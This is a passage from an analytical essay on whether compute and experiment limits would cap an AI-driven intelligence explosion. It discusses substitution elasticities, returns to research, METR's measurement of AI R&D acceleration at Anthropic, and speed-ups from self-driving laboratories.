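If the supply of chips stays fixed while labour grows without limit, the speed of progress approaches a limit. When ρ is −0.2, L^ρ equals 1/L^0.2, which shrinks towards zero as L grows. That leaves (aC^ρ)^(1/ρ), which equals a^(1/ρ) × C. With a = 0.5 and today's chips, the limit is 0.5^(−5), or 32 times today's speed. At ρ = −0.5 it is 0.5^(−2), or 4 times today's speed. A company could not exceed these limits however many AI researchers it ran or however fast they thought.

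| Research labour compared with today | Pace at ρ = −0.5 | Pace at ρ = −0.2 | Pace at ρ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.3 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 100 times | 3.3 | 6.0 | 10 |
| 1,000 times | 3.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 1,000,000 times | 4.0 | 24 | 1,000 |
| Without limit | 4 | 32 | no ceiling |

A pace 32 times today's would fit years of software progress into months, so a ceiling does not by itself rule out an intelligence explosion in the looser sense. But the formula leaves out the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Near the ceiling, extra labour can no longer make up for that difficulty, and progress slows again. More chips would raise the ceiling in proportion, but the speed of progress would then depend on chip production.

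The ceiling is also very sensitive to a, which gets less attention than ρ. Davidson sets a at 0.5 throughout. If a company divided its research budget well, computing's share of that budget would be about a, and Anthropic's research computing in 2025 came to about 60% of its total spending outside customer service. With ρ = −0.2, raising a from 0.5 to 0.6 lowers the ceiling from 32 to 13.

AI researchers' guesses imply a much higher ceiling. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Tom Houlden, reports interviews in which researchers guessed that a tenfold cut in computing would slow them by 40%. At ρ = −0.2, that guess implies an a of only about 0.18, which raises the ceiling to nearly 5,000. The researchers may have been wrong, and companies may not divide their budgets well. But the calculation can give 13 or nearly 5,000 for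 the same ρ, so it is a poor basis for confidence in either direction.

### Four laboratories and two answers

Estimates of ρ for AI research used to come from other industries. Researchers at Epoch AI pointed to a study of American manufacturing that found an elasticity of 0.7 between labour and capital. That makes ρ about −0.4 and the ceiling about 6. According to Davidson, economists' estimates of ρ run from −1.2 to −0.15, with ceilings between about 2 and 100, but few of them relate closely to research.

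Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, studied AI companies instead. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, with 27 observations that each cover one company in one year. If a company keeps its costs down, its response to price changes shows how easily computing and employees can replace each other. When computing gets cheaper relative to wages, a company that can easily swap the two will buy much more computing per employee.

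The first version of the model uses the amount of computing as an input alongside researchers, and the estimated elasticity of substitution between them is 2.58. Anything above 1 means that the two inputs are substitutes, so limited computing would not put a ceiling on progress. The second version replaces the amount of computing with the number of experiments near the size of the largest models, and the estimate is −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that adding researchers without adding large experiments achieves nothing.

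The same decade of spending can support either answer, depending on whether we use the price of computation or the price of a near-frontier experiment. Computation became much cheaper compared with researchers' pay, and wages made up a falling share of what the companies spent. By this measure, the companies were shifting towards the input that had become cheaper, as buyers do with substitutes. But the largest training runs grew so quickly that the price of one near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. If we use that price instead, the companies were devoting more of their money to the input that had become more expensive, which suggests that they could not do without it.

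Neither result deserves much weight. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly data on research computing, so they assumed that every company in every year matched OpenAI's reported 2024 ratio of one dollar of research computing for every three of training. This implies that the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run never changed. They acknowledge that their second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. Because research computing in their data is always a third of training computing, the second version, which adjusts for training computing, uses prices to explain only the number of employees and contains no independent information about how many experiments anyone ran.

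The exercise does show that much depends on which of the two versions is used. If researchers double the efficiency of AI software, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many tests of a model with any given ability. Both inputs in the formula double, so Y doubles too, and the ceiling rises as fast as the software improves.

None of this helps if only tests close in size to the best current model are useful. That model has improved too, but it still uses as many chips as before, so a developer can run no more tests of its size than it could last year. Acceleration would then require improvements to become easier to find as software gets better. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, because human researchers could then have set off an explosion without any help from AI.

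Testing at a thousandth of full size would multiply the number of useful experiments by 1,000, but only once. Whitfill and Wu point out that a fixed advantage like this does not change whether progress keeps accelerating. To change that, tests would have to keep shrinking relative to the largest models, and Chan and colleagues think it is unclear whether they can.

### Davidson's case against a low ceiling

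Davidson thinks near-frontier experiments cannot be essential to AI progress. Over the past ten years, the largest training runs have grown much faster than the total supply of AI chips, so the world has been able to run fewer and fewer experiments near that scale. If progress had depended on their number, it should have slowed, but it did not.

This is his best argument, and it makes the extreme result in Whitfill and Wu's second version hard to believe. It is weaker evidence about what labour can do alone, because during those ten years developers also hired many more people and used far more computing in total, much of it on smaller tests. Nobody has seen what happens when the number of researchers grows explosively while the number of chips stays the same.

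Several of his other objections concern the borrowed estimates of ρ. Economists typically measure it where the ratio of labour to capital varies by about a factor of two, while an intelligence explosion would multiply labour by thousands or millions. They also measure the effect of having more workers rather than cleverer or faster ones. Forethought cites a survey of eight AI researchers whose median guess was that a company would progress six times as fast if all its researchers were as good as its best one.

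Estimates over longer periods also tend to put ρ closer to zero. The economist Charles Jones has suggested that firms need time to find ways of working that suit a new mix of inputs. A factory might take decades to do this, but Davidson expects fast-thinking AI systems to reorganise their research within days or weeks.

He adds that there are several ways to improve AI and only one of them has to avoid the bottleneck. Researchers might learn to extrapolate from small tests, design much better experiments, improve the tools around a model, or use a model's output as training data for the next one. This is a fair objection to a formula in which the scarcer input limits all progress. But a method that needs few experiments would also have to produce large gains, and the improvements it allows could run out before then.

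Davidson chooses a value of ρ by working backwards from how fast he thinks research could go. After talking to AI researchers, he finds a maximum speed-up below 10-fold implausible and one below 30-fold somewhat implausible, which puts ρ between −0.2 and 0. This is a reasonable way to make his intuitions consistent, but the resulting range isn't evidence for them. The table also suggests that the choice of value within this range matters well before labour has grown about 100,000-fold, which is when he says it starts to make much difference. With 1,000 times as much labour, progress is 10 times as fast at one end of the range and 32 times as fast at the other.

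Davidson gives a 10–40% chance that better software alone could multiply effective training compute by at least 100,000 in less than a year, despite limits on computing power. At the recent rate of about tenfold a year, that growth would take five years.

His later paper with Houlden also covers smaller explosions. It gives about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress would happen in one year, and about a 20% chance for more than ten years. It starts from a company whose research labour is 900 times its present level because AI systems have replaced each human researcher with 30 equally capable ones that think 30 times as fast. Five surveyed researchers expected this to make AI progress between 2 and 20 times faster, with a geometric mean of 5. These forecasts assume that ρ is exactly zero, which Davidson had earlier called "likely a bit too high".

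### Does each improvement pay for the next?

Even without a ceiling, acceleration could fail because ideas get harder to find. Researchers summarise this with r, the returns to research effort: the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research input doubles. If r is 2, doubling all the research done so far makes software four times as efficient. In a fully automated laboratory, more efficient software lets the same chips run more AI researchers. Progress therefore speeds up if r is above 1, because each round of research adds more labour than the next round needs, and slows down if r is below 1.

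Chan and colleagues model the growth of software quality as dA/dt = A^(1 − β) × E^λ. A is software quality, E is research labour, λ (lambda) measures how much extra labour speeds up progress, and β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Once AI does all the research, E grows in proportion to A, so A's growth rate is proportional to A^(λ − β). That rate rises whenever λ is larger than β, which means that r, the ratio λ/β, is above 1.

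Chan and colleagues take their estimates of r from a 2025 analysis by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who found central values between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. The uncertainty is large, and only one of the three 90% intervals, from 1.07 to 3.21, lies entirely above 1. The widest runs from 0.38 to 2.71.

Across the three areas, λ averages 1.40 and β averages 1.01, so each doubling of software quality takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the next three take about 3.4, 2.6 and 2.0 months. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress would be more than ten times as fast as at the start, and a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

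A λ of 1.40 is strange, however, because it means that doubling the workforce makes research 2.6 times as fast. People who work side by side usually duplicate some of each other's efforts, and Whitfill and Wu assume that λ is at most 1. With the same r, the tenfold acceleration takes about 23 months if λ is 1 and about 44 months if λ is 0.5. Estimates of r can therefore indicate whether progress would accelerate but leave the timing very uncertain.

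The calculation also leaves out limits on computing. In Whitfill and Wu's model, these limits matter even at ρ = 0, where there is no ceiling. Labour is then one of two inputs and the other, computing, stays fixed, so progress accelerates only if r exceeds 1/(1 − a). With a = 0.5 the threshold is 2, which is above all three of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates. If computing matters as little as the researchers' guess of a 40% slowdown implies, a is about 0.22 at ρ = 0 and the threshold is about 1.3. Whether progress accelerates therefore again depends largely on how much less researchers get done when they lack computing.

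### Gains that appear only at large scale

Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting paper authors in years when computing power was also growing very fast. They may therefore have credited researchers with some progress that came from the additional computing power.

Chan and colleagues give an example from a 2025 paper by Gundlach and colleagues, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. The transformer saves a lot of computing power in large training runs but relatively little in small ones, so much of its benefit came only as developers built bigger models. If the number of chips stopped growing, inventions like this would yield less, and r would be lower than the historical record suggests.

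Scale-dependent gains also make small tests less trustworthy. The transformer resembles the second change in the example at the start of this section, which looks worthless if researchers test it at only one small size. But a careful laboratory could notice the benefit growing with size long before its tests reached the size of a final run. Scale-dependent gains are therefore a reason to test over a wide range of sizes, which takes a lot of computing power, but they do not prove that every good idea needs a near-frontier experiment.

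Estimates of r may also be too low. Chan and colleagues note that most count only a model's initial training and leave out later training and better tools. The estimates also treat improvements in AI as equivalent to adding researchers, although a very large number of mediocre researchers may be unable to do what one genius can.

### Experiments that more chips cannot shorten

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on between 40,000 and 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. By Chan and colleagues' calculation, the third doubling of software quality would take less than three months. If a laboratory started training a new model of this kind after every doubling, its models would be out of date before they finished training.

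If training becomes twice as efficient, a developer can train an equally capable model in half the time. It could therefore use part of each efficiency gain to keep training runs short, rather than to make the model more capable. Davidson and Houlden modelled this and found that their overall conclusion still held. A developer could also keep improving one model instead of training new ones, though Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far such methods can go.

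In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026), head of economics at Epoch AI, makes the more general objection that standard models let research go arbitrarily fast if enough researchers work at once. He imagines engineers who want to double the productivity of a robot factory. They have to find possible improvements, put them in place and test them, probably several times over, and no number of extra engineers could finish the work in ten minutes.

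He sees two such limits in AI research. The first is that some of the calculations in training must wait for earlier ones. More chips allow more training runs at once, but only better technology, such as faster chips, can shorten each run. A laboratory also could not avoid the wait by trying every possible model at once. Even if each of a model's 10 trillion parameters could take only two values, just storing all the possible models would need a structure so large that light could not cross it in the age of the universe.

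The second limit is coordination. A million AI researchers are useful only if they avoid repeating each other's work, learn from each other's results and combine their findings. They have advantages over people, since they can share code and experiment logs instantly and don't need years of training. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

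Better tools can raise the number of researchers who can usefully work at once, so the outcome depends on how fast those tools improve. If they keep up with the growth in AI researchers, the standard forecast holds. If they improve more slowly than that but still faster than technology as a whole, the intelligence explosion happens later. If they improve even more slowly, automation may speed up progress without making it accelerate indefinitely.

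Trammell thinks automated research will still probably lead to an explosion, and he does not estimate which case applies. He proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed time, to find the point at which extra agents mostly get in each other's way. This test would cost little compared with a frontier training run, and its results would be direct evidence on whether the millions of AI researchers in most forecasts could find anything useful to do.

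### More researchers or better ones

Most of these models measure AI research labour with a single number. This implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, regards this as implausible and separates progress in capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from progress in efficiency, how much work a chip does on those tasks.

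In this model, an explosion requires both efficiency and capability to improve fast enough, and fast progress in one cannot make up for slow progress in the other. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its own tasks almost instantly, but people's remaining tasks still hold up research. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more and more tasks, with less computing power for each. The model therefore has two values of r instead of one, and the lower one determines whether progress accelerates. An explosion can begin before AI takes over every research task, as long as the share left to people shrinks quickly enough.

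Tadepalli estimates the two values from recent trends:

- For capability, the return is 3.45, with a 95% interval from 0.60 to 8.22. This rests mainly on the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, which has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. The calculation credits 46% of that growth to better software.
- For efficiency, the return is 1.07, with an interval from 0.45 to 2.52. Efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold, so each doubling of research input has produced only slightly more than one doubling of efficiency.

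Both conditions held in 49% of 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn at random from plausible ranges. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an explosion. The more robust result is that efficiency was the lower of the two in 80% of the simulations.

In the model, knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion happens, more than knowing everything else combined. None of the simulations in the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress produced an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth. Published estimates of that rate differ by a factor of about ten, and the baseline is an average of four of them. The estimate Tadepalli considers most relevant, the fall in the computing needed to reach a fixed score on a science test, would by itself raise the efficiency return from 1.07 to about 1.36. That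 estimate comes from a small set of open-weight models over a short period.

In Tadepalli's model, "compute" means only the chips that run AI researchers. The model leaves out the chips that test their ideas and how a developer should divide a fixed stock of chips between the two uses. The 49% therefore assumes that compute for experiments never runs short, so the model does not settle the dispute over them.

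## What has AI done to the pace of AI research so far?

Forecasters can now compare their models with a measurement from inside one company. Between August and October 2026, staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic studying whether AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that improvement was about twice as fast as before. Anthropic withheld most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

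### Two years of progress in one

METR found that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, also interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training, staffing and the use of AI.

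The index is logarithmic, so this change is larger than it sounds. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the original index rises by about 6.5 points whenever effective compute grows 2.7-fold, so a tenfold increase adds about 15 points. If Anthropic's version scales the same way, a developer whose yearly gain rose from 15 points to 30 would have gone from multiplying its effective compute by 10 each year to multiplying it by 100.

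The estimate is not very robust, however. Other ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR suggests that either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that adding recent unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. METR's overall judgment is "around twice", but it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3.

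METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though it thinks other factors mattered more in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. An earlier acceleration, which Epoch AI found on three of four measures, had little to do with automated research. It apparently happened because developers had introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. These models improved two to three times as fast as others. METR's baseline runs from March 2024 to October 2025, when developers were adopting reasoning models, so it may mix a slower pace with a faster one. METR lists an unusually slow baseline among the ways it could be wrong.

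Anthropic's own estimates were similar. In the public version of its August risk report, the company described a large speed-up from AI, though not yet twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low. It also reports that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for this kind of acceleration.

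The redactions cover key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. The details of bottlenecks are the most serious omission for judging whether experiments limit AI research. Outsiders cannot check METR's public conclusion that no obvious bottleneck would prevent further acceleration over the next year, as summarised in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026).

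If METR is right, AI research has sped up despite the need for experiments. But Anthropic was buying chips throughout, so its record is weak evidence about a software intelligence explosion, in which a shortage of experimental compute should matter most.

### Eight times the code, twice the progress

Anthropic has also reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, estimated the effect on a researcher's total output, and every model he tried gave a gain of more than twofold from coding agents alone. To illustrate, if coding accounts for a third of research in the formula from the previous section with ρ = 0, eight times the code doubles the output, because the cube root of 8 is 2. Kwa assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be, which is doubtful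 if AI systems write longer programs than people do, and some of his colleagues disagree with him.

If experiments were now the limit, that could explain why code rose eightfold while the pace of progress only doubled. The gap could also arise if coding had never been more than a modest part of the work, or if ideas were getting harder to find. The code count is good evidence that writing programs used to slow researchers down, but it doesn't show what slows them down now.

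Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's result. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. The argument has three stages:

- Capabilities depend on both training compute and better methods. If each supplied half of past growth and only the methods sped up, they must now improve three times as fast for the total to double. Cotra allows for a range of two to three.
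- Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and experimental compute keeps to its old trend, labour has to rise by the square of the gain, or four- to ninefold.
- Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the required gain in labour keeps growing. Cotra's guess for today is about tenfold.

Anthropic staff informally report a productivity gain of about twelvefold, which fits the calculation. But this agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because people judge their own productivity badly and the calculation rests on an assumption about how much experiments matter. If labour mattered more, the calculation would have required a smaller gain.

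Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, questions the assumption that experimental compute stayed on its old trend. A company whose researchers suddenly produce more ideas has a strong reason to buy more computing to test them. In the model Tadepalli uses, software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45. If both inputs rise by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the acceleration. Applying that share to METR's 80% attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI.

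On this account, researchers must also have sped up much less than Cotra thinks. If compute rises in step with labour, tripling the pace of software progress takes only a threefold gain in each, far less than a twelvefold gain in labour. So either the staff are exaggerating or compute did not keep up.

Tadepalli infers the extra compute from Anthropic's incentives. Anthropic probably spent more on research computing in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. But the world's stock of AI chips was already growing about threefold a year, and only growth above the earlier trend can explain an acceleration. Extra computing is expensive, and a company has to buy it or take it from training and customers. If labour rose fivefold and research compute only doubled relative to its trend, AI would get about three quarters of the joint credit.

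Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an article that an AI system wrote about Tadepalli's post, quotes one Anthropic researcher as "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute, no longer bottlenecked on code". Another described how people could try ten ideas and see what worked. These few second-hand remarks are weak evidence, but they suggest that code is no longer the main limit on research. They don't show whether the main limit is now compute or ideas, and better AI might relieve a shortage of good ideas without any new chips.

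### When would the acceleration feed itself?

The pace of progress can double once and then hold steady. Above the 15% threshold that Cunningham and colleagues calculated, progress would keep speeding up without more staff or chips, which they call a self-sustaining acceleration.

Their model centres on what they call the core feedback loop: better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds better algorithms. The strength of the loop is the product of its elasticities, each of which measures by what percentage one thing changes when another rises by 1%. If any link is weak, the whole loop is weak. Acceleration sustains itself when the product of three numbers exceeds 1:

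- The return to research. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, which gives a value of 1.
- The response of capability to better algorithms, about 6.5 index points for a 2.7-fold gain in efficiency.
- The response of research effort to capability, or how much more productive research becomes with each extra point. Hardly anyone has measured this.

Suppose researchers make training 2.7 times as efficient, and AI gains 6.5 points as a result. Further ideas are then harder to find, and with a return of 1, research has to become 2.7 times as productive to maintain its pace. Research productivity therefore has to rise by about 15% per point when measured on the logarithmic scale that Cunningham and colleagues use, or 17% with ordinary compounding.

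They estimate the actual gain by comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points more. Anthropic's engineers reported that AI had made them four times as productive by about the end of that period, which is a compounded gain of 9% per point. At that rate, a 6.5-point improvement makes research about 1.8 times as productive, less than the 2.7 times needed. Progress would therefore slow unless the company added people or chips. Meeting the threshold would have required a nearly twelvefold productivity gain from AI over the 16 points.

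The twelvefold gain that staff now report describes their own work, while that threshold applies to research as a whole, including experiments. If labour and experimental compute matter equally, making people 12 times as productive makes research about 3.5 times as productive. By the same reasoning, the original fourfold gain becomes twofold, and the 9% falls to about 4%. This is the clearest way that experiments could already be weakening the loop, although the result again depends on an assumed weight.

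Other changes would push the conclusion the opposite way. The 9% average doesn't show when the gains came. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last eight points, it would have been 19% per point, comfortably above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is probably rising, since the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

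The threshold is also uncertain because it depends on how fast algorithms have been improving. Cunningham and colleagues list several published estimates of that rate, and the table shows what each would imply if research effort still tripled every year.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Productivity gain needed per index point |
|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 18% |
| 3-fold (used in the calibration) | 15% |
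| 3.5-fold | 14% |
| 10-fold | 7% |

The tenfold estimate, by Anson Ho of Epoch AI, covers the whole process of building a model, while the threefold one covers only initial training. With Ho's figure, 9% would be enough. But research effort may now be growing faster than threefold as developers put more chips into coding agents, which would raise the threshold again. The finding that AI progress does not yet sustain itself is therefore a reasonable central guess, but one plausible change to the inputs can reverse it.

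Naam, a futurist and novelist, is more pessimistic in *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?* (2026), and thinks the loop would need to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. In the calibration above, that would mean AI had multiplied research productivity by only about 1.3 to 1.6 over the 16 points. This is hard to reconcile with METR's finding, which appeared six weeks later, because if AI caused most of a doubling in the pace of progress, it probably made research more than 1.6 times as productive.

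Naam also sees no sign of acceleration in the data he examined. A straight line on the capabilities index means that effective compute is multiplying by the same factor every year, and the same data would curve steeply upwards if effective compute were plotted on a linear scale. A straight line is reasonable evidence against self-sustaining acceleration, but not evidence of slow progress. METR's line bends upwards even on a logarithmic scale, so it is more of a problem for Naam than rapid progress alone would be.

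### Better at what can be scored

METR measured performance on well-specified tasks and is uncertain how far the result extends to messier work. Cunningham and colleagues make a similar distinction between narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, and broad ones, which are useful in the wider economy. AI self-improvement requires progress only in the narrow capabilities, so AI could keep getting better at making AI more efficient while its ability to run a business or a hospital improved slowly.

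Even the narrow loop could stall after a burst of progress. AI is likely to help most where checking an answer takes little compute, as with the low-level programs that run calculations on chips. But if such a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, perfecting it can at most double its speed. Testing a new model design takes more compute, so AI may help less there. The burst would look like an acceleration at first, and it would end partly because the remaining improvements needed bigger experiments.

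In *Lossy self-improvement*, Lambert (2026), who writes about training language models, argued in March that friction of this sort would keep progress closer to linear than explosive. He expects agents to do well at lowering a single number, such as a model's error on a test set, but he thinks making many ideas work together, as the best researchers do, is a different skill. He estimates that over 90% of the difficulty of a model's later training lies in gaining the last 1–3% of performance without damaging the model elsewhere. He also expects increasing repetition as companies add agents and computing power.

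Lambert expected a year or more of rapid progress, so METR's result does not refute him. But his argument is mostly about judgment and coordination. If he is right, AI research is slow because its many goals are hard to combine, and more chips for experiments would only partly help.

Cunningham and colleagues report that AI models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours to work on an optimisation problem, but often fail at complex debugging. They also cite a 2026 study by Dhruv Trehan and Paras Chopra of four attempts at autonomous research, a very small sample, which found weaknesses in both research taste and execution. An agent that chooses a poor question or writes faulty code fails long before a shortage of chips can stop it.

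Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude, supervised by people, led under 1% of the company's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August. Anthropic's own models rated the work, and a model may rate a similar model's work too highly. Nobody outside the company has published a check, though Anthropic plans to have independent evaluators monitor such figures.

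The rise is striking even if the level is wrong. But the share of work that AI does is not a measure of how much faster research goes. If Claude did 26% of the original work instantly and gave no help with the rest, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training. The 26% figure shows that people are handing research tasks to AI, but it has no direct bearing on experiments, because an AI-led project has to wait for its training run just as a human-led one does.

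*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) presents a different kind of evidence from inside the companies, based on models' task horizons. A task horizon is the length of the longest tasks a model can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long they would take people. At 80% reliability, horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores are 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured on its own staff's work and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's horizon also grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts Naam criticises had predicted.

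This is good evidence that benchmark horizons overstate what AI can do unaided. It is weaker evidence about the pace of research, since an assistant that fails at long tasks can still save a lot of time on short ones. It also suggests that human labour is still scarce inside these companies, which makes it harder to identify experiments as the main limit than it would be if AI could already do everything else.

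### Measurements that could settle it

The most useful missing figure is the split of developers' computing over time between experiments and the agents that design and program them. OpenAI reported in July that internal coding agents' share of its research compute had grown 100-fold in six months. The share must have been 1% or less at the start, since it cannot exceed 100% now. It would probably have grown quickly from such a low level once the agents became useful, whether or not experiments were scarce.

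How companies divide their chips in the next stage would be more informative. If agents keep getting better and a company still moves chips from agents to experiments, its managers probably think they have more ideas than they can test. If they keep moving chips from experiments to agents, they probably value another hour of an agent's work more than another experiment. Anthropic wants developers to publish how they allocate compute, among other measurements, but one snapshot cannot show which way the chips are moving. During METR's visit, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided compute between capabilities and safety research.

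Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the computing, and twice both. If the answers were 5%, 60% and 70%, experiments would be the main limit, whereas if the first two were swapped, it would be people. A more reliable but more expensive version would randomly assign teams different amounts of labour and computing and compare their results, using AI agents in place of some people to reduce the cost.

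If Anthropic's automation measure keeps rising, it could also help show what limits the pace of AI research. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by the writer Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and does nearly all of it by the end of that year. If that happened and progress were still no faster than today, a shortage of human researchers could hardly be the reason. The remaining explanations would be the need for experiments and the growing difficulty of finding ideas, and giving some teams more chips would help show which mattered more.

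## How much faster can automated laboratories make physical experiments?

Physical experiments matter when further AI progress requires better hardware, or when AI has to learn an ability by acting on real objects. A company short of computing power can buy more chips, but developing better chips requires tests on real materials in laboratories and factories. A software intelligence explosion would not need better chips.

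Better hardware, by making computation cheaper, accounts for only about a sixth of the recent yearly growth in effective compute that Genewein and colleagues estimate, measured on a logarithmic scale. That share would rise if algorithms stopped improving or investors stopped adding money.

AI chips use most of their energy moving data between memory and the circuits that calculate, so manufacturers want to stack the two. But the insulating layers in the stack conduct heat badly, so it overheats. In Discovered Materials' *Material Discovery Bench*, AI models use computation to search for an insulator that conducts heat well. All seven models found new materials that should be stable, and the best found an average of four per run. Only one of the candidates had a plausible recipe, and someone still has to make it.

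### One cycle of a self-driving laboratory

In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses experiments, robots perform them, and the software uses the results to choose the next ones. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) reserves the term for laboratories that do all of this, since a robot that works through a list written by a person is only automated. King's group built two early examples. Adam tested hypotheses about what particular yeast genes do, and Eve looked for drugs by deciding which compounds to screen next.

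Suppose the goal is a catalyst made from four metals, and nobody knows the best proportions. One cycle has four steps:

1. **Propose.** A statistical model predicts how active each possible mixture will be and how uncertain that prediction is. The software picks mixtures that look promising or that the model knows little about.
2. **Make.** Robots weigh the ingredients, mix them and heat them.
3. **Measure.** An instrument records how well each sample works.
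4. **Update.** The software adds the results to the model, which changes its predictions for the mixtures nobody has tried.

Engineers call this way of choosing Bayesian optimisation. Some newer laboratories give the first and last steps to a large language model, which can also draw on what chemists have published.

### Three gains and one long wait

Automation can save time by reducing the number of experiments a project needs, by running more of them at once, and by shortening the time from one round of experiments to the next. These gains multiply. For example, a laboratory might need 600 experiments to find a good catalyst, run 5 at a time and spend 3 days on each round. It would need 120 rounds, or 360 days. An automated laboratory that chooses its experiments better might need only 100, run 20 at a time and finish each round in a day. It would be done in 5 days. Together, the gains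 of 6, 4 and 3 times would make the project 72 times as fast.

Now add a wait that no robot can shorten. How much it matters depends on where it comes.

| Unavoidable wait | Ordinary laboratory | Automated laboratory | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 360 days | 5 days | 72 times |
| 2 days in every round | 600 days | 15 days | 40 times |
| One 180-day test at the end | 540 days | 185 days | 2.9 times |

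A wait in every round reduces the speedup less than one might expect, because the automated laboratory needs far fewer rounds. But a single long test at the end, which better robots can't shorten, eliminates most of the speedup.

Running more experiments at once also usually reduces the gain from having software choose them, because the software can't use any results from a batch until the whole batch is finished. If a laboratory ran 100 experiments in a single batch, none of the results could improve the choice of the others.

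### Fewer experiments

Many studies have measured how many fewer experiments labs need when AI helps choose them. *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 42 studies, mostly of materials and chemistry. It defines the acceleration factor as the number of experiments a reference method needs to reach a given result, divided by the number the AI-guided method needs. The reported factors range from 1.3 to 100, with a median of 6.

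Most of these studies compared software with choosing experiments at random or on a regular grid, which is not how chemists work. Only two of the 33 factors in the review involve people. In the first, experts needed 13 or 14 trials to find the best temperature for a reaction, and the software needed 10. With only one variable to adjust, the software had little room to do better than the experts. The second comes from a search for an electrolyte, where random choice was 1.3 times as efficient as a person. Software was 6 times as efficient as random choice in the same study, so it may have been almost 8 times as efficient as the person.

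The review also describes a larger contest in which an optimiser and 50 expert chemists tried to raise the yield of a reaction by choosing conditions defined by ten variables. The chemists' yields were 15% higher over the first five experiments. The optimiser was ahead on average by the fifteenth experiment, and within 50 it had found the best conditions, which none of the chemists found. Expert knowledge seems to help most at the start, before there are any results to learn from.

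An acceleration factor also depends on the chosen target. In a study of tough, lightweight structures, the software needed 18 times fewer experiments than a grid of tests to match the grid's best result. When the software's own best result was the target, the factor was 56. The highest factor in the review, 100, came from a simulated search that used a model built from earlier measurements.

The seven factors from studies that physically carried out both searches have a median of 18, which suggests that simulation has not inflated the overall figure. Selective publication may have inflated it, since a laboratory has little reason to report that its software barely beats chance. Only about 40% of the 111 papers on self-driving laboratories that Adesiji and colleagues found included any direct benchmark.

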